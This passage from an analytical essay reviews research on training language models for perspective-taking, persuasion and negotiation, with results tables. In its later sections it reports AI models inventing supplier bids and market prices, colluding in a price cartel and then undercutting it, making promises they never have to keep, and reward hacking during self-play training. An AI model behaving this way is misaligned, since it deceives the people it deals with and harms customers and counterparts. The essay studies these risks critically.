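In *PERSO*, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities on arguments between real people. They used 200 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Each thread had one reply that earned a delta and one that didn't. In the inference task, a model read the post and one reply, then chose from four descriptions of what the poster would believe, feel or intend in their response. In the action task, the model read both replies and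 rated how persuasive each was. The higher-rated reply counted as its choice.

| Model or method | Belief | Emotion | Intent | Chose the successful reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4B | 50.0% | 20.5% | 54.5% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.8% | 36.0% | 69.8% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 80.0% | 39.8% | 75.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B, reasoning off | 80.5% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B, reasoning on | 79.0% | 48.8% | 74.5% | 73.0% |
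| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 59.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

Models with higher average inference scores also tend to score higher on choosing replies, with a correlation of about 0.6 across all 15 model settings in the study. But larger models tend to do better at both, so general ability may account for much of the link.

There are also exceptions. DeepSeek V4-Pro was better than its two predecessors at predicting the poster's state of mind but worse than both at choosing the reply that worked. Zamani and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can improve at one ability without improving at the other, although the difference from V3.2 is 14 of 200 pairs and could partly be chance. The two Qwen rows are a more direct comparison because they come from the same model. Letting it reason before answering raised its score on emotions by almost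 eight points but didn't help it choose replies. A smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern.

The action task is a fairly weak measure of persuasive skill, because a model only has to recognise a successful reply, not write one. Always choosing the longer reply scores 65.5%, better than DeepSeek V4-Pro and than the average of the three people who tried the task. The best models must be using something besides length, but that could be a general sense of what makes a good argument rather than an understanding of what would persuade the particular poster.

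### Tailoring arguments to the individual

If understanding people helps to persuade them, a model should persuade people better when it has information about them. The best-known supporting result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants argued a randomly assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

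GPT-4 with the personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of comparisons in which one of them did better. This figure is calculated from the estimated odds of greater agreement, which were 1.812 times as high with personalised GPT-4 as in debates between two people without such data (1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644). The same calculation gives 55% for GPT-4 without the data, which was not statistically distinguishable from 50%. Human opponents were not detectably more persuasive with the data than without it.

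The 64% combines the effect of tailoring with the difference between GPT-4 and a person, though it is often read as the effect of tailoring alone. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data isolates the effect of tailoring. The original paper reported that this difference was significant, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) explains that this was a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds.

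Other experiments have measured tailoring more directly and found that it adds little to persuasion. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) compared GPT-4's tailored political messages with its untailored ones. Both kinds were persuasive, but the tailored messages were no more so, however many personal attributes the model used. Hackenburg and colleagues studied about 77,000 people and found that personalisation added 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale, and no method they tried added more than one point.

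These results are compatible with Salvi and colleagues' wide interval, but the differences in design may also have changed the effect. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to be selective about its arguments. A model with more space can offer many arguments and let the listener respond to whichever matter to her, as o3 seems to have done. In a long conversation, a chatbot with no background information can also learn about the person from what she writes, which would shrink the advantage of having that information beforehand.

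What the model knows about the person also matters. Someone's age and party reveal little about why she opposes school uniforms, and the microtargeting experiment raises the possibility that GPT-4 misjudges what narrow demographic groups believe. The information in Moore and colleagues' game was more useful because it included exactly what the receiver knew and wanted. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment that came closer to this, in which GPT-4 responded to the conspiracy theories that participants believed. Their belief fell by about 21%, and the effect was still there two months later. This doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed, because any evidence against a conspiracy theory has to address that theory. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models people's own written reasons as well as their demographics, with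 little benefit.

The experiments suggest that tailoring adds little to political arguments, where a strong general case already works on many people. Tailoring probably matters more when people want different things and the wrong argument can backfire. This applies to the refund assistant, because the clerk may need a photograph or a manager's permission, which a long message about consumer law won't provide.

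### Saying "I understand your perspective"

A model can also claim to understand someone without having worked out what they think. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, gave three models older ChangeMyView posts and asked each to change the poster's mind. They used classifiers to look for nine social functions in the replies, such as conveying knowledge, pointing out similarities and expressing trust. The phrase in the title is their example of expressing trust.

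Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often in their opening words. Among human comments that had changed a poster's mind, trust was the second rarest of the nine functions. Those comments were more likely than unsuccessful ones to express knowledge (84% higher odds) and similarity (58% higher odds). The models expressed both less often than the successful commenters did.

Even so, when online workers compared 100 successful human comments with replies from GPT-3.5-turbo, they judged the model's reply more likely to change the poster's mind in 83 cases. The workers were guessing how a stranger would react, and only the human comments had been shown to work. Their preference was about the same whether the human comment relied on trust or knowledge, so the study doesn't show that they preferred the model's replies because of expressions of understanding. The three models studied,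 GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, are several generations old.

Evidence on whether such language persuades the person it addresses is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) found in experiments that varying a chatbot's emotional language and personality during conversations about giving to charity changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), people's opinions shifted somewhat more in conversations where the model built rapport and affirmed them, and at least as much as in conversations where it tailored its message. But these tactics were not randomly assigned, and it may be easier for a model to build rapport with someone who is already changing their mind.

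A developer therefore has to be careful about what the training rewards. If users rate how well a model understands them, it can get high ratings by telling everyone that their concerns are valid. That would train a kind of sycophancy without improving the model's perspective-taking. The assistant shows that it understands the clerk by sending the photograph she needs, without having to mention her feelings. Rewarding correct predictions about what someone knows or needs is more likely to produce that behaviour, since a model can't earn that reward with a stock phrase.

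### Helping people and finding their weaknesses

Perspective-taking has many uses that don't involve changing anyone's mind. A tutor has to work out which mistaken idea led a student to a wrong answer. A mediator between a customer and a shop needs to discover that the customer would accept a replacement and that the clerk can approve one without asking her manager. An assistant can also notice that a user has misunderstood its advice. Slater and colleagues expect the ability to plan for other people's beliefs to help with assistance and teaching. In their example, an assistant highlights flight data so that a user realises her friend's plane will be late.

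They also describe how an agent that had done something wrong could misuse it to make another agent look responsible, by leaving some information easy to find and suppressing the rest. In conversation, a model that can tell what a customer misunderstands can correct her or take advantage of the mistake. A model that notices someone is lonely, frightened of losing her job or reluctant to say no can likewise help her or exploit her. Dönmez and Falenska warn that developers could use findings like theirs to make models more persuasive to particular groups.

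Assistants are also gaining access to far more personal information than the six survey answers used in Salvi and colleagues' debates. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that products such as ChatGPT and Claude let users describe their work, interests and values, and also store memories of earlier conversations. A model that draws better inferences from these records could give better advice, or choose the moment when its user is least likely to resist. The small effects of demographic tailoring may be a poor guide to the risk from such a model.

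Perspective-taking is therefore a dual-use skill, but not training it would do little to stop models from persuading people. o3 changed people's minds while asking almost nothing about them, and untailored political messages work nearly as well as tailored ones. A developer who didn't train the skill would give up better tutoring, advice and mediation for a limited reduction in risk. The risk seems greatest in private conversations and negotiations, where success may depend on a fact that the other person hasn't revealed.

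This risk could depend heavily on the training exercise. Moore and colleagues' game is a good test, but training a model on it would be a bad idea because a receiver who knew all nine facts would choose B. To win, the sender has to work out which facts would change the receiver's decision and withhold them, as the refund assistant did when it didn't mention that the customer had dropped the kettle. A safer exercise might reward a model for finding out what a user already knows and telling her what she is missing.

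Even practice with true beliefs could improve a model's ability to deceive. The models in Slater and colleagues' study were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which the team considers a good sign for safety. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested. They didn't train any of the models, so the study can't show whether practice with true beliefs would also help a model create false ones.

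A developer could check whether training has improved persuasion as well as perspective-taking by running the persuasion game before and after training, with the receiver's knowledge and preferences hidden. If the model won 6% of its games against the program before training and 50% afterwards, it has improved at both. The same comparison with human receivers would show how much of that improvement carries over to people, who are easier to persuade than the program.

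## Can social training produce an agent that copes with any social task?

An assistant may have to get a refund from a shop clerk, arrange a meeting with an awkward client or haggle over a used bicycle. Its developer can't train it separately for every situation, so some researchers want to build a generalist social agent, a model that can pursue a goal with almost anyone. They have models practise whole conversations and reward them for the outcomes, which exercises assertiveness, perspective-taking and persuasion together. Whether this can produce a generalist depends on how well the models handle social tasks they haven't practised.

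### Why a pleasant assistant makes a poor delegate

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, argue that ordinary post-training leaves models poorly prepared to act as a user's delegate. Developers usually train assistants to be open, agreeable and helpful to whoever they are talking to. This works well when that person is the user, but when the other party wants something the user doesn't, an open assistant gives away private information and an agreeable one concedes too early.

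The team found both problems in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In a simulated marketplace, the model bought goods for a principal who had set a maximum price, and 62% of its opening messages revealed that maximum or stated the buyer's budget. In another game, two agents divided books, hats and balls. In one round, hats and balls were worth five points each to the model, and books were worth nothing. When the other agent resisted its proposal, the model agreed to take just a book and scored zero.

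Models that give way on factual questions have a similar weakness, but a negotiation usually has no correct answer for the model to defend. How far the model should give way depends on what its principal wants and what alternatives the principal has.

Hua and colleagues say that the leading models also abandon positions after little resistance. But their detailed figures come from a model with only 4 billion parameters, and the larger commercial models they tested did much better in the same games without the team's training.

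### Scoring each remark in a conversation

To reward a model for handling a conversation well, a developer needs a way to score the conversation. Many researchers use Sotopia, a simulated environment in which two agents play characters with private goals. In one scenario, Mia wants space and sunlight for her tomatoes, while Isabella wants to keep the squash plants that are spreading into the same bed. Afterwards, another language model rates how far each character achieved her goal, from 0 to 10. It also rates six other things, including whether she was believable, what she learned and how the conversation affected the relationship.

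A single rating for the whole conversation is a crude guide for training, because a good remark can appear in a conversation that fails and a bad one in a conversation that succeeds. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and judge how much every remark contributed to the result. They calculated the score for a remark as

r = G × A

where G is the rating for the whole conversation and A is the remark's contribution, from 0 to 1. A remark with a contribution of 0.8 earns 7.2 in a conversation rated 9, but only 2.4 in one rated 3. The team scored each remark in this way for progress towards the goal, for the relationship and for gaining knowledge, put the three scores on a common scale and averaged them.

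These scores depend on how the conversation ended, which a model can't know partway through. The team trained a reward model to predict the score from the conversation so far, then used its predictions to train Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning. When GPT-4o instead scored remarks without seeing what came next, the resulting model achieved its goals no better than one that had only imitated example conversations.

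With GPT-4o as both partner and judge, the trained model scored 7.17 for achieving its goals on 14 hard scenarios, ahead of GPT-4o at 6.97. On the full set of 90 scenarios it scored 8.31, slightly behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 8.42 and a rival training method at 8.41. Another method had reached 7.50 on the hard scenarios, but Yu and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because that method's model reasons at length before each remark and theirs does not.

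Since a language model awarded these scores, the trained model may have learned to please language models in particular. The team also asked people to rate how well three versions of the model achieved their goals:

| Training method | GPT-4o's rating | Human rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sotopia-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reinforcement learning for the goal alone | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Sotopia-RL, with all three scores | 7.81 | 5.89 |

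People ranked the methods in the same order as GPT-4o did, but saw only half as much improvement over the earlier method. They also saw almost no benefit from rewarding relationships and knowledge as well as the goal, although GPT-4o rated that benefit at 0.60 points. GPT-4o may overrate how much a friendly conversation achieves. In a further test, a model rewarded only for its relationships scored 7.24 for achieving its goals, about the same as the 7.21 for a model rewarded only for its goals.

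Yu and colleagues also tried five different judges and five different partners, and the improvement held in every case. This makes it less likely that the model was exploiting a quirk of GPT-4o, but all ten were language models and may share some preferences. The people in the study only rated conversations, which is different from negotiating with something to lose.

### One model playing every part

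*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes OMAR, a method in which a model practises conversation with itself, much as AlphaGo practised Go against itself. The model plays every character, each with its own description and goal, and each character receives a reward only at the end. To assign credit, OMAR first estimates how much each turn improved the expected outcome, then divides the credit for that turn among its words.

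The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,200 Sotopia conversations, with GPT-5 rating every character on all seven criteria. A model that practises against itself can improve without its scores rising, because many scenarios give the characters conflicting goals. If a seller learns to hold out for a higher price, the buyer does worse. So the team tested the trained model in 100 conversations with the original Qwen2.5-7B, and it scored higher than a model trained with Sotopia-RL in the same test.

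The improvement was larger on five qualities that the training had not directly rewarded, including persuasion, empathy and willingness to compromise. This suggests that training a model to achieve social goals also makes it more persuasive, whether or not the developer wants that. However, GPT-5 was already rewarding characters for achieving their goals and improving their relationships, and persuasion and empathy help with both. A version of GPT-5 also judged the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-5 scores highly.

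In one of the model's successes, a character who wanted fried chicken told a friend who was trying to eat healthily, "I promise we'll go to a salad bar together tomorrow". Jiang and colleagues count this as strategic commitment, which means using a promise to win cooperation now. The simulation ends before tomorrow, so the model benefits from the promise and never has to keep it. A model could easily learn from such games to promise whatever gets the other person to agree.

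Jiang and colleagues also had serious trouble with reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Bad turns in the middle of a conversation could earn credit if it ended well. The problem was worst in games that one side always wins, however badly everyone plays. The small models repeated the game's instructions, for example, or mixed several languages. To limit this, the team first trained the models to imitate good conversations, including games played by human experts. GPT-5 then checked each turn, and any turn that was unnatural, badly formatted or lacking in reasoning lost its reward. The team also stopped training when too many turns failed the check. They report that training easily broke down without these measures. They conclude that social intelligence can emerge without human supervision, but their method relied on human examples and on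 a stronger model to catch the failures.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model solely to win at Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest, the villagers, try to vote them out. With the trained model, the werewolves' share of wins rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves who survived to the end had concealed their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those who were voted out. This comparison shows that deception helped werewolves survive, but not how much training increased the deception. Lying about being a werewolf is part of the game, and people who play it don't usually become less honest elsewhere. The experiment didn't test whether the same is true of a language model, and the question remains open.

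### An anchor and a walk-away price

Bargaining over a price is simpler than most social tasks, and the result is easy to score without using a model as a judge. Much of the outcome depends on two numbers. A party's walk-away price, or reservation price, is the worst price it would accept. An anchor is an opening offer that pulls the final price towards it.

Suppose the assistant is buying a bicycle listed at $275 for a user who hopes to pay $209 and would pay at most $250. The seller would take as little as $180, but the assistant doesn't know this. Any price between $180 and $250 leaves both the user and the seller better off than no sale, so the assistant and the seller are bargaining over how to divide the $70 difference. If they concede at the same rate, they will meet halfway between the listed price and the assistant's first offer.

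| First offer | Halfway price | User saves, compared with $250 | User's share of the $70 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $209 | $242.00 | $8.00 | 11% |
| $150 | $212.50 | $37.50 | 54% |
| $111 | $193.00 | $57.00 | 81% |
| $70 | $172.50 | No sale | None |

Every dollar the buyer takes off the first offer lowers the final price by 50 cents, until the halfway point falls below what the seller will accept. Real sellers also stop matching concessions when they find an offer insulting, so the best first offer is low but believable.

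The walk-away price protects the user when the seller won't lower the price. If the seller insists on $260, the assistant should leave, because the user would be paying $10 more than the bicycle is worth to her. An assistant that treats any agreement as a success would pay the $260. The assistant also has to keep the walk-away price private. If it mentions that its budget is $250, the seller can hold out for $249 and take $69 of the $70.

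A good alternative strengthens the user's position. If another shop has the same bicycle for $200, the user's walk-away price falls to $200, and a seller who knows this has to match it or lose the sale. But the seller can't easily check whether the other offer is real, so an invented one may work just as well. Rewarding a model only for the final price therefore encourages it to invent offers.

### Teaching a small model to bargain

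Hua and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on six games with a method called SocialRL. In Deal-or-No-Deal, the agents divide books, hats and balls, and in CaSiNo they divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. In Job Interview they negotiate five terms of employment, in Calendar they schedule a meeting, and in Craigslist and Marketplace they negotiate prices. At the end of each game, training rewarded the model for what it had obtained for its principal. In Marketplace, the reward is the buyer's share of the available surplus, shown in the last column of the bicycle table.

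Before training, the model opened below the buyer's target price in 3% of Craigslist games, and afterwards it did so in 78%. In one game with a listing of $275 and a target of $209, the untrained model opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained model offered $150, then $165, refused $250 and paid $190. Imitating example negotiations had already raised the share of low openings to 71%. Reinforcement learning then lowered the opening offers further and slowed the later concessions. At the trained model's average discount from the target, its first offer on the $275 listing would have been about $111.

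It also learned to say no, usually with a counteroffer or an explanation. Rejections rose from at most 3% of its actions to about 14% in Deal-or-No-Deal and 20% in Job Interview. It didn't become ruder, and in CaSiNo the share of polite messages rose from 16% to 59%.

The model trained on Calendar refused more often and so arranged fewer meetings. It arranged one in 74% of games, compared with 92% for a model trained only on Marketplace, although it got its principal the best available slot in 38% of games rather than 16%. The scoring gives zero both for no meeting and for a meeting at the worst possible time, but a user who badly needs to see a client might prefer the badly timed meeting.

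The team first trained a separate specialist model for each game, then trained a combined model on the games one after another. All scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Game | Untrained | Specialist for that game | Combined model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.617 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.482 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.746 |
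| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.538 | 0.590 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.742 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.803 | 0.985 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.708 |

The combined model averaged 0.627, about level with three much larger OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which averaged between 0.613 and 0.625. Hua and colleagues leave GPT-5.5 out of their headline comparison, although it did clearly better. A developer who wants a good delegate could therefore pay more for a stronger general model instead of training a small one in social skills. The combined model had also practised all six games, so its test included new scenarios but no new kind of task.

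### What carries over from one game to another

The specialists' results show more clearly how general the training was, because the team tested each specialist on the five games it had never practised. The table shows how much each specialist's score differed from the untrained model's.

| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
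| Deal-or-No-Deal | – | +0.015 | −0.036 | +0.002 | +0.069 | −0.024 |
| CaSiNo | +0.014 | – | −0.009 | −0.016 | +0.030 | −0.006 |
| Craigslist | −0.019 | +0.018 | – | −0.032 | −0.035 | **+0.317** |
| Job Interview | +0.027 | +0.035 | +0.010 | – | +0.072 | −0.013 |
| Calendar | +0.024 | −0.002 | **−0.151** | **−0.168** | – | −0.002 |
| Marketplace | −0.025 | −0.012 | **+0.184** | −0.108 | −0.033 | – |

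Training on either Craigslist or Marketplace greatly improved performance on the other. Both involve negotiating a single price, so a buyer that has learned to open low and keep its maximum secret can use the same tactics in either game. Gains between other games were small. Training on Job Interview, which involves trading several terms against one another, improved performance on four of the other five games, but never by more than 0.072.

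Hua and colleagues conclude that training on one game helps with related games, but that isolated games transfer nothing. Their results count somewhat more against a general social skill than this summary suggests. Scores fell in 17 of the 30 comparisons, although many of the changes are small enough to be chance. Outside the two price games, practising one game lowered the score on another by about 0.013 on average. The model trained on Calendar lost almost half its score on Craigslist and about a third on Job Interview.

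The combined model's results are slightly more encouraging. It trained on Calendar first and scored 0.621 on it in an interim test. After it practised the two games about dividing items, its Calendar score rose to 0.758, with no further practice on Calendar. But the model's average score depended on the order of training, which the team had chosen by studying the specialists' results. The average was 0.627 with that order, about 0.58 with a random order and 0.562 with an order designed to be bad. If the model were acquiring a general ability, the order of training would probably matter less.

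Practice on many games might still help with an unfamiliar one, even if practice on a single game doesn't. The specialists trained on too little variety to test this, and the combined model had already trained on every game. A developer could find out by training a model on five of the games and testing it on the sixth. For now, these results support training a model on the tasks it will have to do, then testing whether it has become worse at others.

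### Predicting the other side's next move

Perspective-taking is probably the best candidate for a skill that is useful in every negotiation. Hua and colleagues tested this in four of their games by having the model write down at each turn what the other side wanted, what the model would do, and how the other side would react.

Asking the untrained model to write these notes lowered its average score from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it to write them worked better. GPT-5.2 played the games while writing the same notes, and the model scored 0.546 when trained to imitate both the notes and the moves, compared with 0.500 when trained to imitate only the moves. Training on the notes helped in all four games.

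They mainly improved the model's predictions of how the other side would react, raising its accuracy by around 30 percentage points from about 54%. It was already fairly good at working out what the other side wanted, and its accuracy on that rose from 62% to between 63% and 71%. Versions of the model that predicted reactions better also bargained better, but versions that identified preferences better did not. This fits Slater and colleagues' simulated buildings, where models that were good at answering questions about people's beliefs were often bad at using that knowledge. However, the comparison between the two abilities is biased towards predicting reactions, because that ability varied much more between versions.

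The notes still helped when one model learned all four games together. It averaged 0.525 with the notes and 0.495 without them. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign that the notes help the model generalise. But the model had practised all four games, so the result is better evidence that the notes help a model learn several tasks at once than that they prepare it for a new one.

### Unfamiliar partners and problems

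A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference tested agents on unfamiliar tasks. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is a text-based simulation in which several agents interact. In the contest, the agents' interests partly agreed and partly conflicted. The scenarios included negotiations and collective action problems, in which everyone benefits if all contribute but each would rather leave the work to others. Agents did well if they found opportunities for mutual gain with a range of partners.

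The agents fell well short of cooperating reliably, and they did worst in scenarios that required persuasion or enforcing norms. For example, an agent that never tries to change anyone's mind won't be much help to four flatmates who share a dirty kitchen, because somebody has to convince the others that a rota is worth having, then object when one of them skips a turn.

This gives advocates of social training some support, because it suggests that agents lack the skills those advocates want to teach and that persuasion is useful in cooperation as well as competition. However, Smith and colleagues tested agents from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The contest also compared existing agents rather than measuring the effect of training, so it doesn't show whether more practice would teach agents the skills they lack. Practice at haggling seems unlikely to, since it teaches an agent to take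 a larger share of a fixed amount, while the contest rewarded finding ways to make everyone better off.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

The same difference appears in Hua and colleagues' games. In Deal-or-No-Deal, CaSiNo and Job Interview, both sides can gain by trading things they value differently. For example, a worker who cares more about her workplace than her holidays can give way on holidays to a recruiter with the opposite priorities. The specialists improved on the untrained model by an average of 0.07 in these three games, and by 0.39 in the price games and Calendar, where the two sides want opposite things. The scoring varies between games, so the comparison is rough, but the model appears to have learned mostly how to get more at the other side's expense.

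That benefits the user only while the other side hasn't done the same. If the bicycle seller also has a trained agent, it might list the bicycle at $350 because it expects low offers, and the assistant might then open at $75. The halfway price is $212.50, the same as with a listing of $275 and an offer of $150, but both sides have paid for better agents and spent longer haggling. More negotiations may also fail, since each side starts further from a price the other can accept. People without a good agent would pay more or receive less.

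A reasonable reply to this objection is that some social skills are defensive. If an assistant tells every seller its user's budget, the user is already losing money, and training can correct that without making the assistant greedy. Keeping a budget private and refusing a bad deal protect the user whoever she is dealing with, and neither requires the assistant to mislead anyone.

Developers can also change what they reward. In the two games about dividing items, Hua and colleagues compare each result with the best one the delegate could get from a division that is both fair and efficient. A division is fair if neither side would prefer the other's share, and efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. The reward rises most steeply around that best result, so the model has the most to gain from reaching a fair deal. But the reward keeps rising beyond that point,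 so the model can still increase it by taking more than a fair share. To encourage cooperation, a developer could cap the reward at that point or give some weight to what the other side gets.

### Strong bargaining and honest bargaining

The imitation stage of SocialRL also taught the model to back up its offers with claims about the market. The share of its Craigslist messages that referred to market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7% before training to 29.6% after it learned from example negotiations. The game supplies no information about other prices, so the model was making some of these claims up. Hua and colleagues call this bluffing a limitation, but a reward based on the final price does nothing to discourage it.

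Much more capable models do similar things when they run a simulated business. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests them with a benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). The work includes setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record in July, with an average final balance of $11,182, while fabricating bids from suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that another Claude model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was quoting less.

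Models have also misled their competitors. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a contest between three models that were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. The agreement was a price cartel, so customers would have been worse off if Sol had kept to it. Andon Labs reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Games between two bargainers can't teach an agent to avoid this kind of harm, since the people it affects aren't in the conversation.

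Success doesn't necessarily require dishonesty. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as "basically clean". It won its round against other models by charging less. GPT-5.5 was also the best bargainer in Hua and colleagues' comparison, although they don't report how honest it was.

Claude Opus 4.8 shows that honesty isn't enough either. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in other recent Claude models, but Opus 4.8 negotiated worse than its predecessor and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. It lost that money because it believed their lies. An agent can learn to check suppliers, a form of perspective-taking that delegates badly need, without learning to deceive them.

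Vending-Bench tests finished models in a simulation, so it can't show which part of their training led them to lie or how they would behave in a real shop. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that only days before the Opus 5 result was published, Anthropic had described the model as the least deceptive of its recent releases. The two findings could both be accurate if the model is honest with its users but less honest with the people it bargains with on their behalf. The benchmark therefore suggests that developers should test honesty in negotiations separately, since a model's honesty with its users doesn't protect the shop clerk handling a refund claim.

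## How much more persuasive does deliberate training make a model?

The negotiation games measured how much a trained model could get out of other models. Whether training helps a model change people's minds has to be tested on people, and the largest such test so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion* by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025.

British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models between December 2024 and May 2025. The study had 42,357 participants, and its reported total of 76,977 counts some of them more than once. Each model had instructions to persuade the person of a particular position, using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effects below are differences from a control group on a 100-point scale of agreement.

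### Picking the best of twelve replies

The team's main training method was the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that picked the best of at least 12 draft replies based on the conversation so far. If the person objected that a tax on sugary drinks would hurt poor families, one draft might cite sales figures from a country with such a tax, and another might propose spending the revenue on school meals. The person saw only the draft that the reward model predicted would change her view the most.

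Deliberate training of the open 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 models added 2.32 points to an average persuasive effect of 7.3, an increase of about a third. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint, the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive dialogues added only 0.26 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. One likely reason is that some of those dialogues succeeded because the listener was easy to persuade, and a model can't learn anything useful by copying them. The reward model compares drafts written for the same person at the same moment, so differences between listeners don't affect the comparison.

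On commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, picking replies added 0.63 points to an average effect of 9.8, or about 6%. The study's headline claim that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% fits the small Llama model and is a poor guide to the leading ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent drafts, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the effects of the drafts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's predictions have a correlation of *r* with the real effects. The top-scoring draft of 12 then beats a random one by about

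1.63 × *r* × σ

because the highest of 12 random draws lies 1.63 standard deviations above the mean on average. If the drafts vary half as much, the gain halves. Writing more of them helps surprisingly little. With 20 drafts, the number the team used in its last experiment, 1.63 rises only to 1.87.

This method can only choose among replies the model would have written without it. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it could teach a model arguments it would rarely or never have drafted. The team considers its results a probable lower bound because all the drafts in a set followed the same strategy. A reward model that could also choose between strategies would have had more varied drafts to choose from.

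### Cheaper ways to the same effect

The study also measured what a developer could gain without any persuasion training.

| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | 6.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Picking replies, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
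| Ten times the computing power in pre-training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Picking replies, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Imitating successful dialogues | 0.26 | 7.3 |

Telling the open models to argue with facts and evidence worked about as well as using the reward model. Anyone can write such an instruction in a minute, while training the reward model took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Some more sophisticated strategies did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. They included moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out their views before making any argument.

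The figure for computing power comes from a line fitted through 17 models. Among models that the team had post-trained identically, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 1.83 more points, so size seems to help. Among commercial models the estimate was 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are probably much larger than GPT-4o, yet the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than either. Size may matter less for single messages. An earlier study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, found that each further increase in size brought a smaller gain.

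The benefit of conversation is also less settled than the table suggests. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But this study was smaller and could have missed a difference of three points.

The most important comparison for the question of training is between the two versions of GPT-4o. They are probably the same size, and the team attributes the difference in their persuasiveness to OpenAI's post-training. That difference is more than five times what the reward model added to commercial models. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed, so they can't tell whether it meant to make the model more persuasive. But post-training can evidently change a model's persuasiveness a good deal, and a developer that never measures it could release a much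 more persuasive model without noticing.

### More facts, and more false ones

The most persuasive strategy also produced the most factual claims. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion.

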